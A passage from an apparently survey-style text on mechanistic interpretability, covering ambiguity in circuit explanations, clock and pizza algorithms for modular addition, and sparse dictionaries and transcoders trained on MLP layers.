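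Training for longer, until the loss was 10^-5 or lower, slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted but did not change the number of placements per algorithm. The researchers also found several explanations for randomly initialised networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so the ambiguity does not come from training.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One pragmatic response is that if an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that others exist. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions. Wu and colleagues used the same defence in their reply to Makelov and colleagues, arguing that the explanations found by distributed alignment search still predict and control behaviour.

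The two interpretations of the XOR circuit show the limit of this answer. Either one can be used to predict the output, but changing the output by editing u requires knowing which one is right. Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, the interpretations differ on a question that an experiment can settle.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain scan in which a faulty analysis found "activity" in a dead fish, defines an interpretability task by three parts: the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error. When several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. If the tied explanations answer every question perfectly, removing questions can't break the tie, because they will still answer the remaining ones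 perfectly. More informative questions can break it, and swaps are one way to ask them.

The paper's argument also applies to researchers who think a network really implements one particular algorithm. Even if they are right, they still need evidence that singles that algorithm out.

Preferring the simplest explanation seems an obvious remedy, but in the XOR experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity could single one out. Part of the difficulty is that "simplest" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit using a toy network that takes the XOR of five components:

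`y = v_1 ⊕ v_2 ⊕ v_3 ⊕ v_4 ⊕ v_5`

where ⊕ means XOR, v_1 = x_2, v_2 = v_3 = x_1, and v_4 = v_5 = x_1 ⊕ x_2. The two copies of x_1 cancel, as do the two copies of x_1 ⊕ x_2, so the network outputs x_2. The circuit with the fewest components is v_1 alone. But v_2 and v_4 together also give x_2, because x_1 ⊕ (x_1 ⊕ x_2) = x_2, and removing either one breaks the circuit. By the weaker standard that nothing can be removed, there are five minimal circuits: v_1, and the four pairs that combine v_2 or v_3 with v_4 or v_5. Even the strictest count can end in a tie. If the network had a second copy of v_1 and a third component to cancel it, nothing about size would favour one copy over the other.

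Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria drawn from causal abstraction. Anyone proposing an explanation would have to account for every state of the network and justify leaving out any component. For interpretation 1 of the XOR circuit, that would mean showing that v has no effect. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring explanations to pass several kinds of test, and accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

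Other researchers look for what the competing explanations have in common. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent when the sets of networks that could implement them are equivalent, which avoids comparing circuits one by one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend checking which parts of an explanation survive a change of random seed or training conditions, since an algorithm may stay the same while the components that carry it out change.

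### Larger networks

Large networks have too many possible circuits to enumerate. The digit classifier with layers of 200 and 100 neurons has 177,800 connections, and each one doubles the number of subsets to check. Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then enumerated circuits only in the part after the first layer of three neurons. They found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. A network trained on images can therefore have many valid circuits, but this count covers only the variation in its last few layers, which are about as small as the XOR network.

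*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem in large language models too. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with depth and width that some circuits with little overlap must produce nearly the same final vector. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, those small differences don't change the prediction. The paper proves that such circuits exist, but not how often a discovery method would find them.

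Experiments on transformers give conflicting evidence on how much this matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of words, either common or rare. The circuits had different connections, even across repeated extractions with words of similar frequency. But circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa, and in the four larger models a core shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. Makou and colleagues conclude that the discovery algorithm samples from many equivalent circuits.

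This ambiguity is milder than the XOR network's, because the computation appears to be the same and only the circuit found for it varies. But the study did not assign algorithms to the circuits, so it can't show whether one circuit would support several conflicting interpretations.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result with GPT-2 small on sentences that require the model to name the person who receives an object. He varied seven analysis choices, such as how to measure the effect of removing a connection, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers matter and how large the circuit is. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, in 41 percent of cases, was that the early layers matter, and the next most common was that the late layers do. The circuits also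 weren't interchangeable, since they agreed on which examples they got right hardly more often than chance.

Much of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27 percent of the time. Many of the circuits were also poor, with accuracy ranging from 51 to 95 percent depending on size, whereas the XOR study counted only circuits that matched the network perfectly. The 73 percent therefore mixes valid alternative explanations with circuits that fail to explain the behaviour, and it comes from one model and one task.

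Exhaustive search is possible in a large model if it covers only a few neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons for each question in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and patched all 4,096 subsets. For example, when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the models answer "Scar", but patching in activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" makes them answer "Simba".

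Patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer for 28 combinations of model and question. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Finding two ways to change an answer is weaker than finding two algorithms that produce it.

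The choice of unit also affects how consistent a circuit is. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single MLP neurons, across six tasks and five language models. The larger units gave consistent circuits, but removing one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task. Neuron circuits were more specific to their task but much less consistent. Circuits in a plain MLP are also made of neurons, the less consistent unit in this comparison.

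## Modular addition learned with and without attention

Researchers have trained transformers and plain MLPs on the same small problem, addition on a clock face, and compared what the networks learned.

### Numbers on a circle

The task is to compute a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 8 + 6 gives 2. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, often as one-hot vectors (p entries, all zero except for a 1 in the number's position), and outputs one logit for each possible answer c. Most of the experiments below use p = 59, which gives only 3,481 possible inputs. The task became popular because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training sums, fails on all others for thousands of steps, and then quite suddenly learns to answer those too.

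Many of these networks begin with a learned embedding, a matrix that assigns each number a vector. After training, the vectors often lie on circles:

`E_a = (cos(w a), sin(w a))`, where `w = 2πk/p`

The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far around the circle each step from a to a + 1 moves. Frequencies k and p - k give mirror images of the same circle, so p = 59 has 29 distinct frequencies. Adding b to a means rotating by the angle wb. Because a full turn returns to the same point, the rotation needs no separate step to take the remainder.

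### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found a way of adding these angles in a one-layer transformer in 2023. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named it the clock algorithm. It uses two trigonometric identities:

`cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) - sin(wa) sin(wb)`

`sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)`

The readout compares the result with the position of each candidate answer:

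`logit(c) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b - c))`

The logit is largest when c equals a + b mod p. For example, with p = 7 and k = 1, 4 + 5 mod 7 should give 2. The embeddings are E_4 = (-0.901, -0.434) and E_5 = (-0.223, -0.975). The cosine identity gives 0.200 - 0.423 = -0.223 and the sine identity gives 0.097 + 0.878 = 0.975. The resulting point, (-0.223, 0.975), is E_2.

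Each identity multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. An attention head can do this directly, because its output is a sum of vectors multiplied by attention weights, and the weights can depend on one input while the vectors depend on the other. A ReLU layer can only approximate a product, because its output is piecewise linear and a product is curved. It can use the identity xy = ((x+y)² - (x-y)²)/4, but it must approximate each square with straight segments, and a closer fit takes more neurons. It can compute an absolute value exactly with only two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x).

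### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found an algorithm that needs only absolute values in transformers whose attention weights they had fixed to be equal. It starts from the average of the two embeddings:

`(x, y) = (E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a-b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))`

For all pairs with the same answer, these averages lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The average points along half the required angle, or in exactly the opposite direction, so the network has to double the angle. It can do so approximately because |cos t| - |sin t| is close to cos 2t:

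`α = |x| - |y|`

`β = (|x+y| - |x-y|)/√2`

`logit(c) = α cos(wc) + β sin(wc) ≈ |cos(w(a-b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b - c))`

For 4 + 5 mod 7, the average is (-0.562, -0.704), so α = -0.143 and β = 0.794. The logit for 2 is 0.81, and the next highest are 0.53 for 1 and 0.47 for 3. Computing the four absolute values requires eight ReLU neurons. Zhong and colleagues observed similar but more complicated circuits in trained networks.

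The pizza algorithm's logits contain a factor that depends on a - b, unlike the clock algorithm's. The table applies both formulas to two sums with the answer 2.

| Algorithm and sum | c = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, 4 + 5 or 3 + 6 | -0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -0.90 |
| Pizza, 4 + 5 | -0.20 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.56 | -0.20 | -0.81 | -0.81 |
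| Pizza, 3 + 6 | -0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | -0.05 | -0.20 | -0.20 |

The numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so the average of their positions is close to the centre and the correct answer leads by only 0.08. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

### Telling the two algorithms apart

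Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer ReLU transformers on addition modulo 59. When the attention weights are equal, the ReLU layer receives the sum of the embeddings, and they note that such a network can be understood as a ReLU MLP. They used two scores to compare this network with a transformer that learned its attention weights.

Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradient with respect to E_a and its gradient with respect to E_b, averaged over many inputs. It was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with learned attention. We can infer little about the algorithm from the 0.99, because a network that receives only the sum of the embeddings must respond to both in the same way.

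Distance irrelevance, a more informative measure, is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same a - b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In the pizza algorithm, the correct answer's logit depends only on a - b, so the score is low. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the learned-attention network 0.85. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75 percent.

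Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention weights between the two extremes. Those closer to equal attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those closer to ordinary attention mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards ordinary attention. But only 34 percent of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and among networks of two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 percent. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves that they did not explain.

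Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, removed the remaining transformer parts. His network adds the two inputs' two-dimensional embeddings and passes the sum through one layer of 32 ReLU neurons, with no skip connections or normalisation, so it is a plain MLP whose first matrix treats both inputs alike. With p = 17, the embeddings formed circles or grids. Where they formed a circle, the regions that the network assigned to each answer were shaped like pizza slices. At most 18 in 100 networks formed circles at any setting of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. At the setting with the most circles, networks with circles averaged 60 percent accuracy on unseen sums, and those without averaged 47 percent.

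### ReLU neurons as sample points

Zhong and colleagues had run the ReLU layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how it does so in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They studied a one-layer transformer with p = 59, constant attention and 512 ReLU neurons. A skip connection carries the summed embeddings past the ReLU layer, but this connection contributes little to the logits.

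Most of the neurons have one dominant frequency, which is the same in their input and output weights. Neuron i responds to the sum of the inputs with a phase shift φ_i, and its output weights follow a cosine with phase ψ_i. The network has four main frequencies, and for each of them ψ_i is almost exactly 2φ_i. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a - b, the neurons of one frequency compute

`Σ v_i × ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ_i)) × cos(wc + 2φ_i)`

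where v_i is the size of neuron i's contribution. This is how one approximates an integral with rectangles, where each neuron supplies the height of the curve at one point φ_i and v_i is the rectangle's width. The integral has an exact value:

`∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b - c))`, for φ from -π to π

Multiplying this by |cos(w(a-b)/2)| gives the pizza's logits.

Five neurons with evenly spaced phases approximate the integral closely. With a = b = c = 0 and phases of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, the ReLU outputs are 1, 0.309, 0, 0 and 0.309. The output weights of the three active neurons are 1, -0.809 and -0.809. Multiplying each output by its weight and adding the results gives 0.5. Multiplying that by the spacing of 2π/5 gives 0.628, compared with 0.667 for the exact integral.

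The phases of trained neurons are less evenly spaced. For one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as uneven as the gaps between randomly placed points. The network has more than a hundred neurons for that frequency, which makes up for the uneven spacing.

Yip and colleagues tested the account by using it to bound the layer's error without running the layer on any input. They split ReLU(x) into x/2, which is linear and can be handled separately, and |x|/2. For the |x|/2 part, the curve being integrated changes by at most 2 per radian, so at a distance d from a neuron's sample point the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2d. Summing these worst cases over all the rectangles, and adding a term for how far each ψ_i is from 2φ_i, bounds the error for every a, b and c. The calculation takes time proportional to the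 number of weights, which is far less than running the layer on every pair takes when p is large.

| Frequency | Actual relative error, from running all inputs | Upper bound from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, which would be impossible if the phases were unrelated. A bound of 1 or more would be useless because it would allow an error as large as the quantity being computed. The bounds are still at least ten times larger than the true errors, and Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to an incomplete understanding of how the errors from the uneven rectangles cancel.

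They repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. Those 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82 percent of these. The account therefore describes most but not all of the networks.

The overall logits of the main network looked more like the clock's. The clock formula fitted them with an R² of 0.98, against 0.86 for the pizza formula. Much smaller terms in the same neurons explain the difference. Most neurons also have a secondary frequency, twice the main one, which adds to the logits roughly

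`-(π/2) cos(w(a-b)) cos(w(a + b - c))`

times a small weight. For 3 + 6 mod 7, cos(w(a-b)) is -0.90, so the secondary term raises the correct answer exactly where the pizza is weak. For 4 + 5 it is 0.62, so the term lowers an answer that already has a comfortable lead. A network can therefore produce nearly clock-like logits while its ReLU layer mainly runs the pizza algorithm.

The doubled phase also appears in a network with no embedding, attention or skip connection. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons whose input was the sum of two one-hot vectors, with p = 23. After training, each neuron used a single frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. They describe the result as a majority vote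 in which the errors of individual neurons cancel.

### Separate weights for the two inputs

A plain MLP that receives a and b side by side can use different weights for each. A neuron's input is then

`cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)`

which equals

`2 cos((w(a+b) + φ_a + φ_b)/2) × cos((w(a-b) + φ_a - φ_b)/2)`

The second factor still depends on a - b, but the difference φ_a - φ_b shifts it by a different amount in each neuron. If φ_a and φ_b are independent and the output phase is φ_a + φ_b, averaging over many neurons removes the dependence on a - b. Each neuron then contributes about 0.135 × cos(w(a + b - c)) on average. This is the clock's formula, although no part of the network multiplies a function of a by a function of b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built this way gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

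Width matters because individual neurons are noisy. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) calculates that a neuron's contribution to the correct logit has a standard deviation of about 0.48, more than three times its average. With p = 97, networks built from the formula were 37 percent accurate with 64 neurons, 98 percent with 256 and 99.99 percent with 512.

Swaroop also trained such networks, with 256 neurons. In every neuron with a clear frequency, the output phase was almost exactly φ_a + φ_b, but the input weights were close to square waves (which jump between a high and a low value) rather than cosines. Constructed networks with square-wave input weights were slightly more accurate than those with cosine weights, which may be why training produces square waves.

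Swaroop then trained networks on data in which 30 percent of the sums had wrong answers. They scored 0.40 percent on unseen sums, below chance. He read off each neuron's frequency and phases and replaced its weights with perfect waves, which raised the score to 95.8 percent. He takes this as evidence that the network had already encoded much of the algorithm. The result is also a warning for reverse engineering, because an idealised network that gets the right answers may leave out parts of the original that determine its behaviour.

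### Four architectures compared

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared the four ways of combining the inputs under similar conditions, with modulus n = 59. They trained 703 networks of each kind with one hidden layer. All four kinds embed each number with the same learned matrix and end with a ReLU MLP.

| Network | What the ReLU layer receives | Typical phases for a and b | Shape of the first-layer inputs |
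|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | E_a + E_b | equal | disc |
| Constant attention | equally weighted sum | nearly equal | disc |
| Learned attention | sum with learned weights | nearly equal, slightly more spread | disc |
| MLP-Concat | E_a and E_b side by side | largely independent | torus |

The phases determine the shapes. If φ_a = φ_b in every neuron of one frequency, the neurons' inputs depend only on E_a + E_b, which has two coordinates and fills a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs keep the two circles separate, which takes four coordinates and gives a torus, the surface of a ring. In the examples that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted, two principal components explained over 99 percent of the variance in the first three kinds of network. MLP-Concat needed four components, each explaining about 25 percent. The learned-attention example was a clock network that they downloaded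 from Zhong and colleagues' collection.

They also recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly in every network, and measured how much these patterns differed between architectures (0 means identical). The transformers with constant and learned attention differed by 0.03. MLP-Add differed from the two transformers by 0.10 and 0.12, and MLP-Concat differed from the other three networks by 0.17 to 0.29. The two plain MLPs differed more from each other than either did from the transformers.

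Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. On their account, all four architectures map a torus to a circle, and the networks that add the embeddings work with a flattened version of the torus. They also say the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

Results in their appendix give some reason to doubt the second claim. The difference in gradient symmetricity between constant and learned attention was 0.78, which they label "very strong". This measure can exaggerate differences, since it gives a larger one, 1.27, between MLP-Add and constant attention, which both add the embeddings. They argue that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance mainly detect whether the two phases are equal. MLP-Concat's scores support this, because they resemble those of an extreme clock even though the network has no attention.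 But they also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks receive a term that depends directly on a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Learned attention thus appears to do a small part of the multiplication, while the ReLU layer does most of it, much as in MLP-Add.

### One algorithm or several

MLPs and transformers also appeared to differ in how many frequencies they use. Gromov and others found that MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use about n/2 frequencies, which is essentially all of them. The networks of Swaroop and of He and colleagues fit this pattern. One-layer transformers typically use three to eight.

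In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues showed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies in MLPs falls to a handful when they have a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer. Attention was therefore not the cause of the difference in earlier comparisons, which had changed the embedding and the attention together. The embedding has 128 coordinates for 59 numbers, so it doesn't let the network compute anything it couldn't compute from one-hot inputs, and the difference must arise in training. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why it occurs.

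They propose that all these networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem finds a number from its remainders. If a number c from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows c to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the only number in that range that belongs to both sets.

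A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so exact cosets aren't available. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on a neuron's circle. At frequency 17, adding 7 moves a number one place round the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than twice 59. The numbers 0, 7, 14, 52 and 45 are therefore near neighbours, and a neuron that responds strongly to one of them responds to the others. Neurons with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and adding up the outputs across frequencies singles out the number that all the groups share.

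The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. With m frequencies chosen at random, the correct logit exceeds every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

`m > (2 ln n - 2 ln(2 - 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) - 1)`

For a lead of a tenth of the maximum logit (δ = 0.1) and a probability of one half, this gives four frequencies for n = 59 and eight for n = 5,900. In the paper's experiments, the number of frequencies in networks with trainable embeddings did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

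To test the neuron model, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted sine waves. In MLPs of one to four layers, separate waves in a and b alone could keep accuracy at 100 percent. In transformers, layers after the first also needed waves in a + b. For the composite modulus n = 66, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, as the theory suggests.

Whether this makes the networks "the same" depends on how much detail the description leaves out. The abstract algorithm specifies a modest number of frequencies and neurons that pick out approximate cosets. It does not specify how the network combines a and b, so a clock and a pizza can both satisfy it. One-hot MLPs with a single hidden layer use far more frequencies than it requires. A researcher predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs to know whether its logits depend on a -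 b, which the abstract algorithm does not specify.

### From arithmetic to natural data

All of this work relied on knowing the right coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows why they matter, using a one-layer transformer that multiplies numbers mod 113. Earlier researchers had applied the ordinary Fourier transform to such networks and found energy spread over every frequency, which suggested a complicated algorithm. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 mod 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 3 × 9 = 27 becomes 1 + 2 = 3. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out in the embedding, and 496 of the 512 neurons had a single dominant frequency, compared with none in the original order. There is no comparable theory for ordering the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a medical record, so an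 analyst who finds no simple structure there can't tell whether it is absent or hidden by the choice of coordinates.

Modular addition is also unusually uniform because every number plays the same role. Rotating all the embeddings together turns one correct sum into another, which is why hundreds of neurons can behave as samples of a single curve. Features of natural data differ in how common and useful they are, and many neurons may not share one formula. Yip and colleagues could bound their layer's error because the integral had an exact solution. They think some of their steps could be adapted to MLPs without such a solution, but did not test this.

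Finally, the researchers could check every possible input, and most of the networks they analysed gave the right answer on nearly all of them. A classifier for 28-by-28 images has too many possible inputs to check, and it makes mistakes. An explanation of the classifier would have to account for its mistakes as well as its correct answers, which the modular addition experiments rarely required.

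## Sparse dictionaries trained on feed-forward layers

In modular addition, researchers know from theory that the useful coordinates are positions on a circle. Dictionary methods are meant to learn useful coordinates from the activations, so they should also suit data that has no such theory. Researchers at Anthropic first tried them on handwritten digits.

### Digit classifiers

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, describes the attempt. The team chose MNIST because they expected it to be easier than language. In a digit classifier with no hidden layer, each logit is a weighted sum of pixels, so plotting its weights as an image shows which pixels count for and against that digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons already looked inscrutable, and the team knew of no mechanistic account of how such a network works.

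One team trained fully connected ReLU networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each, then ran several dictionary-learning algorithms on the activations with many settings. The resulting features often looked interpretable. Each corresponded to a single digit, and several typically captured slightly different ways of drawing the same digit. The team took this as a sign that the networks match each image against a set of templates.

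Learning several templates per digit, one for each way of drawing it, would be a natural way to improve on a classifier with no hidden layer, which has only one template per digit. It would also suit superposition. Each image shows one digit drawn in one way, so few templates are active at once, and they interfere little even if they share neurons.

The team had also considered that the features might be parts of digits, such as edges, lines or loops, which a later layer could combine, but they found none. Dictionaries trained on the images themselves do contain such parts. In *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013), an autoencoder with 64 units in its first layer and 1,024 in its second learned short segments of pen strokes from MNIST, so the lack of strokes in the classifiers can't be due to the images.

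One possible reason is that only a linear readout follows a classifier's last hidden layer, so that layer's features have to be ones a linear classifier can combine. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) trained a linear classifier on the features of autoencoders that keep only the k most active of their 1,000 hidden units. With k = 100, the features were very local, and the paper describes them as too primitive for a linear classifier to combine into digits. With k = 25, the classifier's test error was 1.35 percent. The position of the last hidden layer can't explain why the team also found no strokes in the earlier layers of their deeper networks.

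Anthropic's researchers doubted that the templates were the networks' "true features" and thought they might only be clusters of similar images. If a layer used a fixed set of, say, 200 features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly until the dictionary had about 200 entries and then level off. The team looked for such an "elbow" as dictionary size and sparsity varied, but did not find one.

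Low error was possible only with a dictionary about as large as the dataset or with many features active on each image, and neither kind of dictionary is informative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and a dictionary with one feature per image can reproduce every activation vector with a single active feature, like a lookup table. If all features may be active, 64 features that copy the neurons reproduce a 64-neuron layer exactly.

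The team was most convinced by evidence that the features had the right effects on the output. Multiplying a "0" feature's direction by the readout weights raised the probability of the digit 0. This shows that the features relate to what the network has learned, but clusters of similar images would pass the same test. For example, a feature's direction could be the average activation vector of a group of images that the network correctly labels 0. The readout is linear, so multiplying this average by the readout weights gives the group's average logits, apart from a constant offset. Since 0 has the highest logit for every image in the group, it also has the highest average logit.

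As with linear probes, a comparison with untrained networks would help separate the network's contribution from the data's. Images that look alike tend to produce similar activations even in a layer with random weights, so a dictionary might find templates there too. The notes report no such comparison for MNIST. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes the comparison for transformers and reports the result in its title. Such metrics are usually computed by having a language model describe what activates a feature, then scoring how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. A good score can therefore reflect regularities in the data rather than anything the network learned.

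Anthropic's researchers suggested two reasons why small MLPs have been hard to reverse engineer. The networks may store features in superposition, which the dictionaries only partly undo, or they may be too small to have learned clean abstractions. The missing elbow is consistent with both explanations. The researchers then studied language models, where they again found interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the true or complete set.

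*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues, reports "mixed success" on the MLP blocks of language models. Many features were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, which leaves fewer usable features than neurons, except in the early layers.

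No later dictionary study appears to have settled the question for ReLU digit classifiers. The clearest progress on MNIST came from bilinear networks, which replace the ReLU with a product so that researchers can analyse the weights directly.

### One neuron with several meanings

An SAE represents each feature as a direction, and the activation along that direction is taken to measure how strongly the feature is present. Two other experiments in Anthropic's notes found neurons that do not fit this description. Both used one-layer language models trained with a penalty that kept most neurons inactive.

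In the first model, one neuron responded to three unrelated kinds of input: "it" with "'s", "and" with "/", and "many" or "some" with "of". No other neuron's activation distinguished these cases, so an analyst looking only at the neurons could not tell which one applied. The model still made sensible predictions for each because the residual stream carries information past the MLP block, and the readout combines that information with the neuron's output.

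In the second model, the MLP's output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it. This severely reduced performance and removed the extra source of information, but neurons still had several meanings, even when only one neuron was active on each input. One neuron was weakly active on personal pronouns, where the model predicted words such as "was" and "had", and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy", where it predicted "acy".

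A single number can encode several outcomes because the readout is linear and a softmax follows it. Anthropic's example has three mutually exclusive features, A, B and C, which a neuron represents with activations of x = 1, 2 and 3. The output is

`softmax(x, 3x - 3, 5x - 8)`

| Activation x | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, -3 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
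| 3 | 3, 6, 7 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 |

Each logit is a linear function of x. The logit for A is highest when x is below 1.5, the logit for B when x is between 1.5 and 2.5, and the logit for C when x is above 2.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 keeps these boundaries and gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

The same construction works for any number of features. Adding x - 1 to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged and turns the three lines into 2x - 1, 4x - 4 and 6x - 9. These are 2kx - k² for k = 1, 2 and 3. Since 2kx - k² equals x² - (x - k)², the largest logit is always the one whose k is closest to x. One neuron could therefore encode ten digits if its activation is precise enough.

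A dictionary can't represent this well. A single neuron's activation can grow in only one direction, so an SAE would most naturally learn one feature with strengths 1, 2 and 3, as if C were a stronger version of A.

A plain MLP can't use the arrangement in the first model, because nothing bypasses a layer. But it could encode features by magnitude. The classes of a digit classifier are mutually exclusive, as the example requires, and a ReLU in a later layer can separate weak from strong activations. Anthropic does not report looking for this encoding in the MNIST networks. In the language model, the penalty on activations encouraged it. The result shows that the encoding can arise when nothing bypasses the MLP, but not that it is common in plain MLPs.

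### Connecting features across layers

Features in one layer are more useful if an analyst can work out how they produce features in the next. This is difficult with SAEs because, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing how earlier features affect it means accounting for all of those neurons.

*Learning Interpretable Features with Sparse Auto-Encoders*, a student project, encountered a version of this problem on MNIST. Its author trained SAEs on a four-layer classifier with 98 percent accuracy, and tried to link the features of two layers by the matrix

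`W_2 = E_2 W D_1`

where D_1 turns the first layer's features into activations, W is the network's own weight matrix, and E_2 encodes the second layer's activations as features. Starting from this matrix, training became stuck at a poor solution, and a random starting point gave a much lower loss. The formula contains no term for a ReLU, which may be part of the reason.

A transcoder avoids the problem by predicting a block's output from its input, so there is only one nonlinearity between the two. Let e_j be the encoder vector of feature j, d_j its decoder vector and b_j its offset. If x_l is the input to block l, the feature's activation is

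`f_j = ReLU(e_j · x_l + b_j)`

In a transformer, feature i of an earlier block adds f_i d_i to the stream that block l reads, so its direct contribution to the activation of feature j, before the ReLU, is

`f_i × (d_i · e_j)`

The first factor depends on the input, and the second is fixed and describes the connection between the two features. If f_i is 2 and d_i · e_j is 0.5, feature i adds 1. If the dot product is negative, feature i makes feature j less likely to activate. Normalisation adds a scale factor. Like the virtual weights between blocks, the formula applies to any two features where one comes from an earlier block.

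The same formula works in a plain MLP if the analyst trains one transcoder for each layer to predict h_l from h_(l-1). But it applies only to features in adjacent layers. In the digit classifier with layers of 200 and 100 neurons, the decoder vectors for the first layer have 200 entries, which match the encoder vectors of the second layer's transcoder. They can't match the columns of the readout matrix, which has 100. A first-layer feature can affect a logit only through the second-layer features, so its effect on the logit for class c is a sum over the active ones:

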